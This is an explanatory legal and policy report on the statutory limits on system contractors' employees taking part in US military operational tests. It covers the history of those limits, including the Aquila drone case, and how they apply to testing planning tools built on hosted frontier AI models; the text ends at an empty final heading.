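# Limits on system contractors in US operational testing, and their application to frontier AI

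## Operational testing and the people who take part in it

Before the United States military buys a major new system in quantity, ordinary troops try it in the field under conditions close to combat. This trial is called an operational test. Section 4171(d) of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces, limits the role that employees of the system's maker may play in it. The limit dates from the 1980s, long before anyone considered testing software built on a large AI model that only its maker can run or repair.

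In a hypothetical case, an Army division headquarters is testing a planning tool in a two-week field exercise. The tool drafts routes and supply schedules using an AI model that a private company built and runs on its own computers. On the fourth day, the model starts routing fuel convoys over a bridge that the staff have already marked as destroyed. A few hours later, it stops responding. The soldiers restart their laptops and check the network, but this doesn't help because the fault is in the model or the computers running it, which only the company's engineers can access. Someone on the test team has to decide whether to call them.

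A few of the contractor's best engineers, watching a single exercise, can keep almost any product working, and the test results would then describe the product plus those engineers. Excluding them could also make the results misleading if the Army plans to have the same engineers on call in wartime. Congress addressed this problem by barring the contractor's employees from the test, except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to operate, maintain and support the system in combat.

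### Developmental and operational testing

A contractor's role in testing its system depends on the kind of test. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes developmental testing as work that contractors and the government both do to get feedback on a design before initial production or deployment. GAO describes operational testing as the government's work, meant to establish how effective and suitable a system is in realistic conditions before full-rate production or deployment.

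In a developmental test of the planning tool, engineers would check whether it does what its designers intended. They would give it road networks with known answers, count the impossible routes, double the message traffic, fix what broke and run everything again. The company would take part, since its engineers do the fixing. Operational testers would check whether a tired division staff using the tool can move a division while an enemy jams its radios. A tool can do well in the first kind of test and badly in the second, for example if its routes are flawless but arrive an hour after the commander needed them.

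*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's main policy on operational testing, directs operational testers to use contractor and developmental test events as much as they can. They need a formal scoring process to decide which of the resulting data are good enough. Data from tests that the contractor helped to run can therefore reach the final evaluation even when its employees take no part in the operational test.

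### The legal definition

Congress defined operational test and evaluation in section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code as a field test, "under realistic combat conditions", of any item or key component of weapons, equipment or munitions. The test is meant to determine whether the item is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". The definition also includes evaluating the results, so the analysts who go through the planning tool's output a month later are still doing operational testing in the legal sense.

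A model's score on a laboratory benchmark does not meet the definition because it is not a field test. Nor does a demonstration by the company's own trainers, because they are not typical military users, who in the example are staff officers with perhaps a week's instruction. The words "key component" may matter for AI because they seem to allow a test of the model inside the tool as well as the tool itself. Congress added in section 4171 that an assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the test a program must pass before full production.

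Section 139 uses the words "effectiveness" and "suitability" without defining them, but the department defined both in its 2024 instruction. Operational effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in the environments it will face, including under enemy interference. This measures the unit's performance, so even a brilliant tool scores badly if it slows a headquarters down. Operational suitability is how well troops can put the system into the field and keep it working there. The factors the department lists for suitability include reliability, maintainability, safety, manpower, logistics and training.

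In the example, the convoys and the missing bridge are evidence about the tool's effectiveness, while the outage and its repair are evidence about its suitability. If the tool needs four of the company's engineers on call day and night, the testers should record that as a manpower and logistics requirement, which they cannot do properly if the engineers fix problems remotely without telling them.

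Low-rate initial production is the small first batch that a manufacturer builds, partly to supply articles for testing and partly to get the production line working. Under section 4171, the Secretary of Defense may not let a covered weapon program go beyond this batch until its initial operational test is complete. Software has no real equivalent, since copying a program costs almost nothing. The department's instruction instead ties the initial operational test of software to decisions about fielding and full deployment. That link is Pentagon policy, whereas the limit on production is set by statute and applies only to programs of a certain size and kind.

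### Who does what

The program office buys the system. Its program manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, draws up the budget, and confirms that the system is ready for its operational test. The manager has an interest in a good result, which is one reason someone else runs the test. The manager also sets up a working group of testers, users and specialists. For AI systems, the group advises on what access testers will need to the algorithm, the data and the model. The contract has to reflect that advice before anyone signs it, or testers may find out during an exercise that they have no right to the model's logs.

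The system contractor is the company under contract to design and build the system. It also takes part in developmental testing and often maintains the system after selling it. A planning tool could have two makers, a defense company that wrote the tool and an AI developer that supplies the model.

The operational test agency plans and runs the operational test. It is a government organization that reports to the chief of its military service, outside the program office's chain of command. The main ones are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center. They are independent of the people who buy the system, but not necessarily of developmental testing. The Army's command does both developmental and operational testing, according to the 2012 sixth edition of the Defense Acquisition University's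 *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*, a teaching text. At that time, one part of the command ran most of the field tests and another evaluated the systems.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the agencies. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and must give Congress the reasons for any removal. Under section 139, the Director is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition and may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. Congress also barred the department from giving the Director any responsibility for developmental testing other than advising on it.

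Operational testing of a major defense acquisition program may not begin until the Director has approved the plans, including their funding, in writing. After the testing, the Director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the congressional defense committees have that report.

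The Director can also send observers to any operational test, and has a right to all records and data "in the Department of Defense" that the Director considers necessary. For a tank or a radio, that probably covers most of the relevant records. It may not cover the logs of a model that runs on a company's own servers, so the safe course is to secure access to them by contract.

The Director's office has less capacity for this work than it had two years ago. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered it to drop any function not required by statute and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The list of programs under its oversight shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle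 and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Outsiders can also see less of the work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in August 2026 two members of Congress protested that the office had taken all its public reports off its website.

In the made-up exercise, neither the company nor the program office should decide whether the engineers come in. Once a test has begun, the department's instruction forbids the team to depart from the approved plan without consulting the commander of the operational test agency. For a program on the oversight list, the Director must also agree. If nobody can reach the Director's on-site representatives in time, the test lead may go ahead with a revised event but must report the change as soon as possible. The bar on contractors still applies under a revised plan, because it is set by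 statute and the procedure for changing a test is only policy.

Only Congress can change a statute. The department's instructions and manuals bind its staff, but the department can rewrite them. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its test policies by the end of the year. Guidebooks are generally optional. For AI, the department has issued a manual on operational testing, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), and a guidebook on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

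### Frontier models and how they run

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model may draft a supply schedule, translate a message and write computer code. The maker of a planning tool adds instructions, data and a user interface to such a model. Frontier AI advances much faster than the military buys weapons. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programs.

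Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run, copy and modify the model. Because weights are just files, a company cannot get them back after releasing them. Companies with the most capable models usually keep their weights private.

Hosting means running a model on computers and serving its answers to users. The host starts and stops the machines, divides their capacity among customers and can record users' inputs and the model's outputs. The developer may host the model itself or give a working copy to a cloud company or the military to host.

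An update is any change to the model, or to the software around it, that can alter the model's answers. New weights are the most obvious example. Even with the same weights, the answers may change if the vendor rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every request, tightens a safety filter or replaces a search tool. Users of a hosted model may not notice an update, and testers who collected data before and after one have in effect tested two systems.

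Elicitation means using prompts, tools, further training or the removal of safeguards to bring out the most a model can do, or its worst behavior. A tester who asks a few plain questions and gets poor answers learns little about the model's limits. The developer's staff often have the most practice at elicitation, and some of it requires access to the model's weights.

### Buying weights and buying a service

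The military can acquire a model in two basic ways. One is to obtain the weights and run its own copy on its own machines. The test team can then keep the same version throughout the exercise, save every log, and give the model the same inputs again to see whether the fault returns. On the fourth day, the Army's own technicians could at least have reloaded the model, if they had suitable hardware and the skill to run it. But even with the weights, they might have no idea why the model chose the destroyed bridge, and might want to ask the people who trained it.

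If the military buys access to a model as a service, its users send requests over a network and the vendor's computers return answers. The military can change its own prompts and software, but it can freeze, inspect or repair the model only as far as its contract and the vendor allow. It avoids the cost of running the model and gets improvements as they are released. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, these improvements can arrive during a test.

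Many arrangements lie between the two. A vendor may install its model on government-owned machines inside a classified government network but let only its own cleared employees access the weights, so that the company keeps the power to restart or alter the model. A contract can also divide those powers, for instance by letting soldiers restart the service and hold a version fixed while only the vendor may change the model.

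## What section 4171 forbids and what it allows

The first sentence of section 4171(d), the contractor bar, prohibits anyone "employed by the contractor for the system being tested" from being "involved in the conduct of" the operational test that subsection (a) requires of a major defense acquisition program (roughly, one above a cost threshold set by Congress). The second sentence, the combat-role exception, lifts the bar "to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans" for the contractor's employees to take part in the system's "operation, maintenance, and support" when it is "deployed in combat".

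The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list no change to either sentence since Congress enacted the section in 1989. Congress has renumbered the section, so documents from before 2022 cite the same rule as section 2399. Congress also rewrote some of the text around subsection (d), which makes (d) harder to read.

### Whose employees

A "person employed by" a company is most naturally someone on its payroll. A broader reading would also cover anyone who works under the company's direction, such as a freelance engineer or a technician from a staffing agency. Under the narrow reading, a company could return an excluded expert to the test by moving them off its payroll. Congress titled the subsection "Impartiality of Contractor Testing Personnel", and a consultant who hopes for more work from the company is hardly more impartial than its staff, so a cautious tester would exclude both.

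The bar applies to a contractor's employees whether or not they worked on the system being tested, so it covers an engineer who joined the company last week and a sales manager who has never seen the code. The summary at the top of PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an online copy of the statute, limits the bar to employees "who worked on a system", but the statute itself has no such limit. The bar covers only people, however. If the vendor's software detects a crash and restarts the model without human help, it is hard to identify an employee who took part in the test. Testers would still need to know about the restart, because it affects their reliability figures.

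The phrase "the contractor for the system being tested" is harder to interpret, because many companies may have built parts of the same system. The narrow reading covers only the prime contractor, which holds the government's contract for the whole system. The broad reading covers every company that supplies a part, including subcontractors and component makers.

Subsection (e), which limits who may advise on a test and set its criteria, supports the narrow reading of subsection (d). It covers companies that helped to develop or produce a system "for another contractor of the Department of Defense", wording that plainly includes subcontractors. Congress left those words out of (d), and lawyers usually presume that such a difference within one statute is deliberate.

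The broad reading also has some support. Under Title 1 of the U.S. Code, a singular noun in a federal statute normally includes the plural, so "the contractor" can mean several companies. This argument is strongest when the government has a separate contract with each company, for instance if the Army buys the planning tool from one firm and the AI model from another. It is weaker if the AI developer's only contract is with the firm that wrote the tool.

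Section 4171 could also apply to the developer if the model itself were the system being tested, but an AI model would seldom qualify by itself. Although the U.S. Code's definition of operational testing includes a field test of a "key component", subsection (a) requires a test of a whole program, a major subprogram or an element of the missile defense system.

If the rule covers the program in the planning-tool exercise at all, the narrow reading requires the defense company that wrote the tool to keep its staff away, but allows the AI developer's engineers to attend, even though they can do much more to change the routes. That result is odd, but the narrow reading is probably still the better reading of the words. The statute does not stop the testers from excluding the AI developer in their plan, and they have good reason to do so.

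### Which activities, and which test

On a narrow reading, people are "involved in the conduct of" a test if they help run it, for example by operating equipment or collecting data. On a broad reading, anyone who affects what happens is involved, including an engineer who tells a soldier over the phone which button to press. Both readings seem to include evaluation, because it is part of the legal definition, so an employee who helps the analysts interpret the logs afterward has probably broken the rule.

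Subsection (e)(3) gives the narrow reading some support. It bars certain contractors from being involved "in any way" in setting the criteria for a test. Subsection (d) lacks the words "in any way", so perhaps it permits some slight involvement.

The combat-role exception is good evidence that repairs count as being "involved" in the conduct of a test. Congress lifted the bar for employees who will operate, maintain and support the system in combat, and it would have had little reason to do so if the bar did not cover those jobs during a test. So when the model stops responding on the fourth day, the prime contractor's engineers may restart it only if the exception applies to them.

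That argument leaves unclear whether a contractor's employee may watch the test or train the soldiers the week before. Training is the greater concern, because an instructor who knows the test scenario can prepare the soldiers for that scenario.

The words "required under subsection (a)" tie the bar to the initial operational test. In subsection (b), Congress required the Director to approve plans for "operational testing of a major defense acquisition program" generally, so its use of the narrower phrase in (d) is evidence against reading the bar to cover every operational test of the program.

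This matters a great deal for software. Suppose the planning tool passes its initial test in March and the vendor replaces the model in September. The Army may well run another operational test on the new model, but subsection (d) would not bar the vendor's engineers from it. Nor does the subsection bar them from trials held before the initial test. Any limit on contractors in those events has to come from department policy, the contract or the test plan.

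### How far the exception goes

The bar does not apply "to the extent that" the Secretary plans to use contractor staff in combat, so what employees do in the test has to match what they would do in a war. Had Congress written "if" instead, a plan to use a single technician in combat would have let any of the company's employees take part in the test.

If the Army plans to send two of the company's technicians with each division to install software and replace broken machines, two technicians may do that work in the test. The company may not use the exception to bring in its chief designer or to have the technicians rewrite the tool's instructions.

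The statute is less clear about how exact the match must be. It does not mention headcounts, working hours or response times. On the strictest reading, all of these are part of the "extent", so a help desk that would take four hours to answer in wartime should not answer in thirty seconds during the test. A looser reading would compare only the kind of work. The strict reading fits the words better and makes the test more useful, because a unit's performance can depend heavily on how soon its tools are working again.

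The exception covers "operation, maintenance, and support". The more sensible reading takes each job separately and lifts the bar for whichever one the employee will do in combat. Read literally, the "and" might limit the exception to employees who will do all three, which would exclude a mechanic who only maintains an aircraft, even though the Air Force planned to rely on that mechanic in combat. Scoring the results is not on the list, so the exception does not let an employee with a real combat role as a technician help decide whether the system passed.

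Remote staff can probably qualify as providing "support," which is important for a model that runs on its vendor's computers. The word may mean only help given alongside the troops, or it may include an engineer who answers calls from an office in Virginia. The phrase "when the system is deployed in combat" favors the second reading, because it requires the system to be in combat and the statute does not mention where the employee has to be.

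Work that a contractor does only in peacetime does not qualify for the exception. If a company maintains a radar at its home base but soldiers will take over when the unit goes to war, soldiers should maintain it in the test. The case is harder when contractor staff will support a system for its first two years, until the Army has trained its own people. If the Army would send those staff to a war that began in the first year, they seem to fit the exception. But the test results would then apply only to those two years, and the testers would know little about how well soldiers could maintain the system in the third year.

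### What could prove the plan

The exception depends on what the Secretary of Defense "plans". A plan approved by a responsible official should be enough, although a literal reading could require the Secretary's personal decision. Section 113 of Title 10 lets the Secretary act through subordinates unless a law forbids it, and Secretaries do not normally decide details such as how many technicians accompany a radio. A program manager's confidence that the company would help in a war should not count as a plan.

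Section 4171 does not require the plan to be in writing, though it does require the Director to approve test plans in writing under subsection (b) and to make a written determination before granting a waiver under subsection (e). It also sets no date by which the plan must exist, but the present tense of "plans" suggests that it should exist when the employee takes part. An official could therefore produce a plan the week before a test, or claim afterward that there had been one all along.

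The best evidence that the Secretary plans for the company's employees to support the system in combat would be documents that contain binding commitments. These might include a contract that obliges the company to support units in combat, a budget that funds this support, and a wartime staffing plan with places for the company's employees. A contract that lets the company withdraw its staff when fighting starts would count against the claim, as would a support plan written just after the model failed. The testers could ask for the evidence when they write the test plan, and list in the plan what each employee may do, to avoid arguing about the Secretary's intentions during the test.

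The department might not carry out a plan even when there was good evidence for it. Subsection (d) does not require the Secretary to follow the plan after the test, or to repeat the test if the plan changes. If the Army later decides to do without the technicians, its test results will be for a system it no longer intends to field in the same form.

### No waiver

Section 4171 contains a waiver for the limit on hiring advisers in (e)(1), but it does not cover the contractor bar in (d) or the rule on setting criteria in (e)(3). Under (e)(1), the Director may not hire anyone for advice on testing a system if that person took part in developing, producing or testing it for the military. Under (e)(2), the Director may waive "the limitation under paragraph (1)", meaning (e)(1), after determining in writing that there are sufficient steps to keep the advice impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General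 then has to review the waiver.

The Director therefore cannot waive the bar on the company's engineers taking part in an initial operational test, and section 4171 does not give the Secretary that power either. The Secretary can change what the exception allows by changing the plan for combat, but this should mean actually arranging for the company's employees to support the system in war. Any other exemption would have to come from a different statute.

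### The definition that Congress moved

The opening words of subsection (d) limit it to a major defense acquisition program "as defined in subsection (a)(2)". This cross-reference worked in the older text, section 2399 of the U.S. Code, because subsection (a)(2) defined such a program as a conventional weapons system that was a "major system" and was "designed for use in combat".

In January 2011, Congress rewrote subsection (a) without changing (d). Subsection (d) still refers to paragraph (a)(2) for the definition of "major defense acquisition program", but (a)(2) now defines two other terms instead. A "covered major defense acquisition program" is a major defense acquisition program that involves buying a weapon system that is a major system. A "covered designated major subprogram" is a large part of such a program that the department manages as a separate unit.

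Read literally, the contractor bar might now apply to nothing. Courts generally avoid a reading that leaves a provision with no effect, and nothing in the 2011 wording suggests that Congress meant to repeal the bar. The obvious solution is to read (d) as if it contained the word "covered". Another is to give "major defense acquisition program" its ordinary meaning in Title 10, which includes large programs that are not weapon systems. The two readings have much the same effect in practice, because the bar applies only to a test that subsection (a) requires, and (a) does not require a test of a large program that buys no weapon system.

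The choice matters more for the other items subsection (a) covers. Congress added major subprograms to (a)(1) in 2011 and elements of the ballistic missile defense system in 2017, but mentioned neither in (d). The bar probably applies to major subprograms, because (a)(2) defines them as parts of covered programs. The argument that it applies to missile defense elements is much weaker. They appear only in (a)(1), and an element need not be a major program itself. An element that is not one must still complete an initial operational test, but subsection (d) does not clearly keep its maker's employees out of that test. The omission looks more like an oversight than a deliberate decision, although a court might be reluctant to supply the missing words.

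Subsections (b) and (c) use another definition, from section 139. As PolicyRisk summarizes it, that definition includes any program the Director labels a major defense acquisition program. The Director can therefore bring a smaller program under the rules on approving test plans and reporting results. The label does not appear to make the contractor bar in subsection (d) apply, because (d) does not use that definition.

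The notes in the U.S. Code record what Congress did to the section, not litigation over it. A program's lawyers would need to search for court rulings and bid-protest decisions on subsection (d) before relying on any of these readings. The question is unlikely to come up in a bid protest, in which a losing company challenges the award of a contract, because (d) governs conduct in a test that usually happens years after the award. It might come up if a losing company complained that the winner's price assumed a role for the winner's own staff in the operational test.

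### Simulation and recorded cases

Subsection (h) stops the department from replacing the required test with an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation or program documents such as design specifications. Because of the word "exclusively", testers may still use a simulation as part of their evidence.

When Congress enacted this in 1989, the distinction was fairly easy to draw, because a simulated missile is a set of equations and a real one is a physical object that can miss its target. Software is harder to classify. Suppose the testers take 10,000 requests that staff officers made in earlier exercises, feed them to the planning tool and check the routes it returns. The tool is the real product, running the same code that the division would use. One could argue that this test is no more a simulation than running an engine on a bench.

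On the other view, replaying old cases is simulation if the term includes an artificial environment around a real product. The testers have simulated everything except the tool. No officers are there to misread a route or ask a follow-up question, and no enemy reacts to what the tool recommends. The testers cannot tell from recorded requests what the staff would have typed next if the tool had given a different answer.

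The department can decide whether the replay satisfies subsection (a) without settling this. Running 10,000 recorded requests on a server is not a field test, whatever the testers call it. The conclusion would be different if staff officers used the tool in a command post while a computer generated the enemy's movements. The enemy would be simulated, but the officers' decisions and mistakes would be real, so the assessment would not rest exclusively on simulation.

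A test plan with 10,000 replays and a single afternoon in the field is a harder case. The word "exclusively" does not rule it out, because the plan includes some field testing. The Director would still have to approve the plan as adequate, and could reasonably refuse if most of the questions about the tool depend on how people use it.

Subsection (h) also affects what work the company's employees may do. If the replay is a separate study that does not count toward the initial operational test, the contractor bar does not apply and the company can run it with its own engineers. If the testers' plan makes the replay part of the initial operational test, the people who run it are helping to conduct that test, so the same work by the company's engineers could be unlawful.

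In subsection (h), "computer modeling" means representing a system mathematically to predict how it would behave. An AI model is itself part of the system under test, so soldiers who use one in the field are not doing "computer modeling" in this sense.

### What Congress changed in 2025 and proposed in 2026

The copy of section 4171 that PolicyRisk updated on September 22, 2026 has no amendment later than 2021. But Congress has since substantially narrowed the rule's reach without amending it. Section 218 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, created an alternative route for testing certain programs. Programs on this route are exempt from any legal requirement to hold an operational test tied to a milestone, and Congress named the initial operational test in section 4171 as an example.

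Section 218 does not mention the contractor bar in subsection (d), but that bar applies only to tests "required under subsection (a)". If subsection (a) no longer requires an initial operational test of a program, the bar does not apply. The Army could still choose to hold one, and subsection (d) would not prevent the company's employees from taking part.

Two groups of programs qualify. The first is programs that the Secretary designates after issuing guidance on the new route. That guidance was due within 180 days, or by mid-June 2026. The second is programs "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after the day the act became law, and these do not appear to need a designation. A commentary in War on the Rocks described section 218 as giving certain software programs access to alternative routes without guaranteeing it. That description fits the first group well, but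 the text is stronger for the second, since Congress wrote that each covered program "shall be exempt".

The "and" in "software and covered hardware" is ambiguous here too. It could mean that a program must involve both, which would exclude a planning tool that the Army buys as software alone, or it could list two kinds of purchase that each qualify. The second reading is more plausible for a law meant to speed up testing of things that change often.

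The new route keeps independent oversight. The military services must collect raw data throughout a program's life, and the government must own all raw test data. For programs on the oversight list, the Director gets unrestricted access to the data and evaluates them independently, but may not require prior approval of a test. The services can use data from the company's own development and testing, with a process for validating them independently "if needed". For programs on this route, a system in which the company is expected to supply some of the evidence has therefore replaced a law that keeps its employees out of one test.

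Congress may soon change the exemption. Section 211 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), its defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, would redefine the second group as new programs on the software acquisition pathway, a separate purchasing process under section 3603 of Title 10. This would remove the puzzle about "and". Software programs outside that pathway would return to the ordinary rules unless the Secretary designated them for the new route. Those rules include the contractor bar for programs that are large enough and buy a weapon system. The House bill, in the text published by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, would require the Director to have enough deputies to supervise the office's work.

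Neither version was law when the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) listed their progress in July. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, after Democrats had blocked the Senate version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, an undated summary of the separate spending bill, cites the authorization act by its Senate bill number.

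## Why Congress kept contractors out of the test

Congress enacted the first version of the contractor bar in October 1986, with no exception for contractor staff who would accompany the system to war. It added that exception in December 1987, and in November 1989 it moved both the bar and the exception into a new section on operational testing, where they remain. The leaders of the two committees responsible gave two reasons for the bar, and the exception makes sense under only one of them.

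### Complaints about contractor help

GAO had been criticizing operational tests since about 1970. Its *Weapon Performance* (1986) drew on 63 reports that GAO and others had issued since that year, and counted 32 cases in which a test did not adequately reproduce the conditions in which troops would use the weapon. The count includes unsuitable sites and missing equipment as well as the wrong people, so it does not show how often contractors were the problem. GAO released the report on December 23, 1986, two months after Congress first enacted the bar, so it cannot have prompted the bar, but most of its complaints had appeared in earlier reports.

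One of its examples is the F/A-18, a Navy and Marine Corps fighter. When the Navy tested whether the fleet could keep the aircraft flying, the contractor provided maintenance and supply support. The contractor's equipment, procedures, transport and stocks of parts differed from the fleet's. The testers therefore could not fully evaluate how often the aircraft would be available and could only describe trends in how well the supply system supported it.

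More than two years after the Marines activated three F/A-18 squadrons, Navy and Marine units still relied heavily on contractors, mainly because automatic test equipment had arrived late. Contractors were running electronics repair shops at two naval air stations. The testers had partly anticipated this and had urged the Navy in their report to get the equipment sooner, but they could not measure how the fleet would manage without the contractor. GAO did not accuse the company of cheating, and its criticism would apply even if every contractor mechanic had been honest.

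GAO also described a motive for dishonesty. Drawing on Senate hearings from June 1983, it explained that weapons tended to go into production before anyone had tested them properly because contractors' profits and jobs depended on production, and Pentagon officials and officers had their own reputations at stake. The contractor bar does not address the motives of those officials and officers.

Congress also knew of a test in which the contractor had actively taken part. *Weapons Testing* (Chelimsky, 1988), GAO's testimony to a House panel, reports that the Director was questioned about the test during hearings on the fiscal 1987 defense bill and promised to make sure it would not happen again. Congress put the contractor bar into that same bill.

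### The first version

Congress included the rule in *Public Law 99-661* (1986), the defense authorization act of November 14. It had already enacted the rule twice, in catch-all spending laws of October 18 and October 30, according to the source note in the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* (2014). The rule was nevertheless a permanent part of Title 10, not a condition on one year's funding.

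The original contractor bar consisted only of what is now the first sentence of section 4171(d). Without the present second sentence, a company's mechanics had to stay out of the test even if the military planned to take them to war. Congress put the bar in section 2366, which dealt mainly with live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive, or fire a missile at a target to see what damage it does. The Secretary of Defense could waive a live-fire test that would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but not the contractor bar. The President could suspend any part of the section, including the bar, in time of war or mobilization.

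GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) summarizes a letter that the chairmen of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees sent to the Secretary on January 5, 1987, to explain what they had intended. The chairmen wanted the people who operated, maintained and supported a weapon in its test to be typical of those who would do so in combat. They also wanted the processing and evaluation of test data to be completely objective, with no possibility "or even appearance" of manipulation by the contractor. The letter is good evidence of what the committees' leaders wanted, though a court might give it little weight because two members wrote it after the law had passed. It also contains the idea behind the combat-role exception, which Congress enacted eleven months later.

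### The Aquila

By then the Army was two months into a test of the Aquila that broke the new rule. The Aquila was a small unmanned aircraft that carried a television camera over enemy territory to find targets and direct artillery at them. Soldiers tested it at Fort Hood, Texas, from November 17, 1986, three days after the authorization act became law, until late March 1987. It completed all its required tasks in only 7 of 105 flights.

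In the test, the contractor's employees did all the maintenance above the level of the individual unit, because the Army had not trained soldiers for it and the necessary test equipment did not yet exist. They also did some of the simpler maintenance that soldiers were supposed to do. Soldiers took an average of 34 to 59 minutes to repair a fault, depending on the subsystem, against a requirement of 30. GAO thought even these figures were too favorable, because contractor staff had done some of the repairs or helped with them.

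The second way was through the conferences that scored the system's reliability. An Army panel judged how serious each incident was and assigned it to a cause such as hardware, software or human error. GAO's staff attended three of the five conferences and watched the contractor's representatives argue for better scores. For two failed launches, a representative argued that the crew could have launched a backup aircraft, and the panel scored the incidents as maintenance matters rather than mission failures. The representative did not mention that one of the crews had tried a backup aircraft and found it unserviceable.

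On another occasion a parachute opened while the aircraft was still on its launcher. The contractor argued that this could happen only if the soldiers had not seated an electrical cord properly, so the panel recorded an operator error. GAO found no evidence that the soldiers had done anything wrong. Developmental testing had already identified the cord as a problem, and the Army planned to have it redesigned.

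Whether failures were classified as human error or equipment failure made a large difference to the results. Counting only equipment failures, the Army calculated that the Aquila could complete a mission without a serious failure 69 percent of the time, close to the required 75 percent. With soldiers' errors included, the figure was 49 percent. The Army had set no requirement for the second figure, so each failure that the contractor could attribute to a soldier brought the Aquila closer to passing the only reliability standard it had to meet.

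### The Army's ban and the combat-role exception

In December 1987 the Pentagon's Inspector General concluded that the test had violated section 2366. GAO's general counsel agreed in a letter to Senator William Roth, who had asked for the review. In the letter, Hinchman (1988) also described a policy the Army had drawn up in February 1988. The policy severely restricted contractors' part in operational tests of their own weapons and in collecting and assessing the data, and it banned them from scoring conferences, "even as observers". GAO's *Comments on Army Contractor's Involvement in Operational Weapons Testing* (1988), a short summary of the letter, calls the policy "proposed", so the Army may not yet have put it into force.

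Hinchman thought the restrictions would prevent a repetition of what had happened with the Aquila, "if adhered to". The Army had reason to exclude even observers, because a silent company representative in a small meeting may still affect what others are willing to say, and may not stay silent. But the restrictions were Army policy and did not bind the Navy or the Air Force.

Congress had meanwhile relaxed the statute in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989*, which became law on December 4, 1987. The National Academies' *The Live Fire Test Legislation* reprints section 2366 before and after that act. The later version adds the combat-role exception as the second sentence of the paragraph on contractors, in almost the same wording as today's.

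The exception came in the same month as the Inspector General's finding, but the Aquila did not necessarily prompt it. It would probably not have helped the Army anyway. The Army planned to use contractor staff for the harder maintenance until 1995, four years after the first units were due to receive the aircraft, but GAO pointed out that the Army could not rely on having them if war broke out. The exception would therefore not have covered their repairs, let alone their arguments about scores.

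### A section of its own

On November 29, 1989, Congress gave operational testing its own section of Title 10, numbered 2399, through section 802 of Public Law 101-189. It kept both sentences of the contractor rule and placed limits on hiring outside advisers next to them. It apparently left out the President's power to suspend the rule in wartime, which had applied to everything in section 2366. The present section contains no such power, and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code do not record the removal of one since 1989.

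Keeping a company's employees out of a field test achieves little if the military relies on the company's data instead of the test. This was a concern in June 1989, when Conahan (1989), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, told a Senate subcommittee that the services' operational test agencies had to predict how weapons would perform from data supplied by contractors and development offices. The agencies feared for their independence. For three weapons, the Navy had prepared such predictions to support a decision to start production, without any operational test. Conahan accepted that early predictions were useful when there was no hardware to test, but did not accept them as a replacement for testing. The new section's rule against relying exclusively on modeling, simulation or program documents fits this concern, but it covers only the initial operational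 test, not the earlier decision to start low-rate production.

The section became 4171 on January 1, 2022, when Congress reorganized the acquisition laws in Title 10.

### Bias and realism

The first reason in the chairmen's letter is realism, since people who know a system unusually well can hide the difficulties that ordinary troops will have with it. The second is bias, since a company gains if its system passes and its employees therefore have a motive to make the results look good. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both apply to most contractor staff in most tests, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

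Suppose an engineer from the company that runs the planning tool's AI model has no interest in the sale and reports every fault. The model stops responding on the fourth day of the exercise, and the engineer, who wrote the recovery software, has it working again in six minutes. The log records this accurately, but if the division would go to war without that engineer, six minutes is a poor forecast of how long its staff would be without the tool. Chelimsky made the same point about mechanics. Contractor maintainers are usually better trained and more experienced on a system than the troops who will take over from them, so testers can learn little from their performance about how the troops will do.

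Military crews, as well as contractors, can make a test unrealistic. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), the study behind Chelimsky's testimony, examined the operational tests of six major weapons, including the Aquila. The operators were atypical in four of the six, usually because they came from an unusually skilled or experienced group, which Chelimsky called "golden crews". Support staff were atypical in four of the five tests where the question applied, mostly because contractors helped with maintenance. The contractor bar can deal with the problem of atypical support staff, but it does not prohibit a service from picking its best soldiers for a test.

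The opposite case is a person who has an obvious bias but belongs in the test. Two company technicians who will accompany the division to war may want the tool to pass as much as anyone else in the company does. But a test without them would be a test of a unit that the Army does not plan to send. Congress chose to let them take part, so the exception accepts some bias to keep the test realistic, although the subsection's heading refers only to impartiality.

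Realism matters much less in a scoring conference, because nobody holds one in combat and an expert's presence there does not make the soldiers' performance look better than it was. The objection to having the contractor there is almost entirely about bias. This may explain why Congress limited the exception to operation, maintenance and support, the jobs that have to be done in a war.

A technician who qualifies for the exception is still biased. Someone who knows that a large contract depends on the next two weeks may work harder than they would in the third month of a war, or fix a small fault without recording it. The statute's only safeguard against this is to limit the technician to the planned role. A careful test team would have someone else record each call for help and what the technician did in response.

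### The objections

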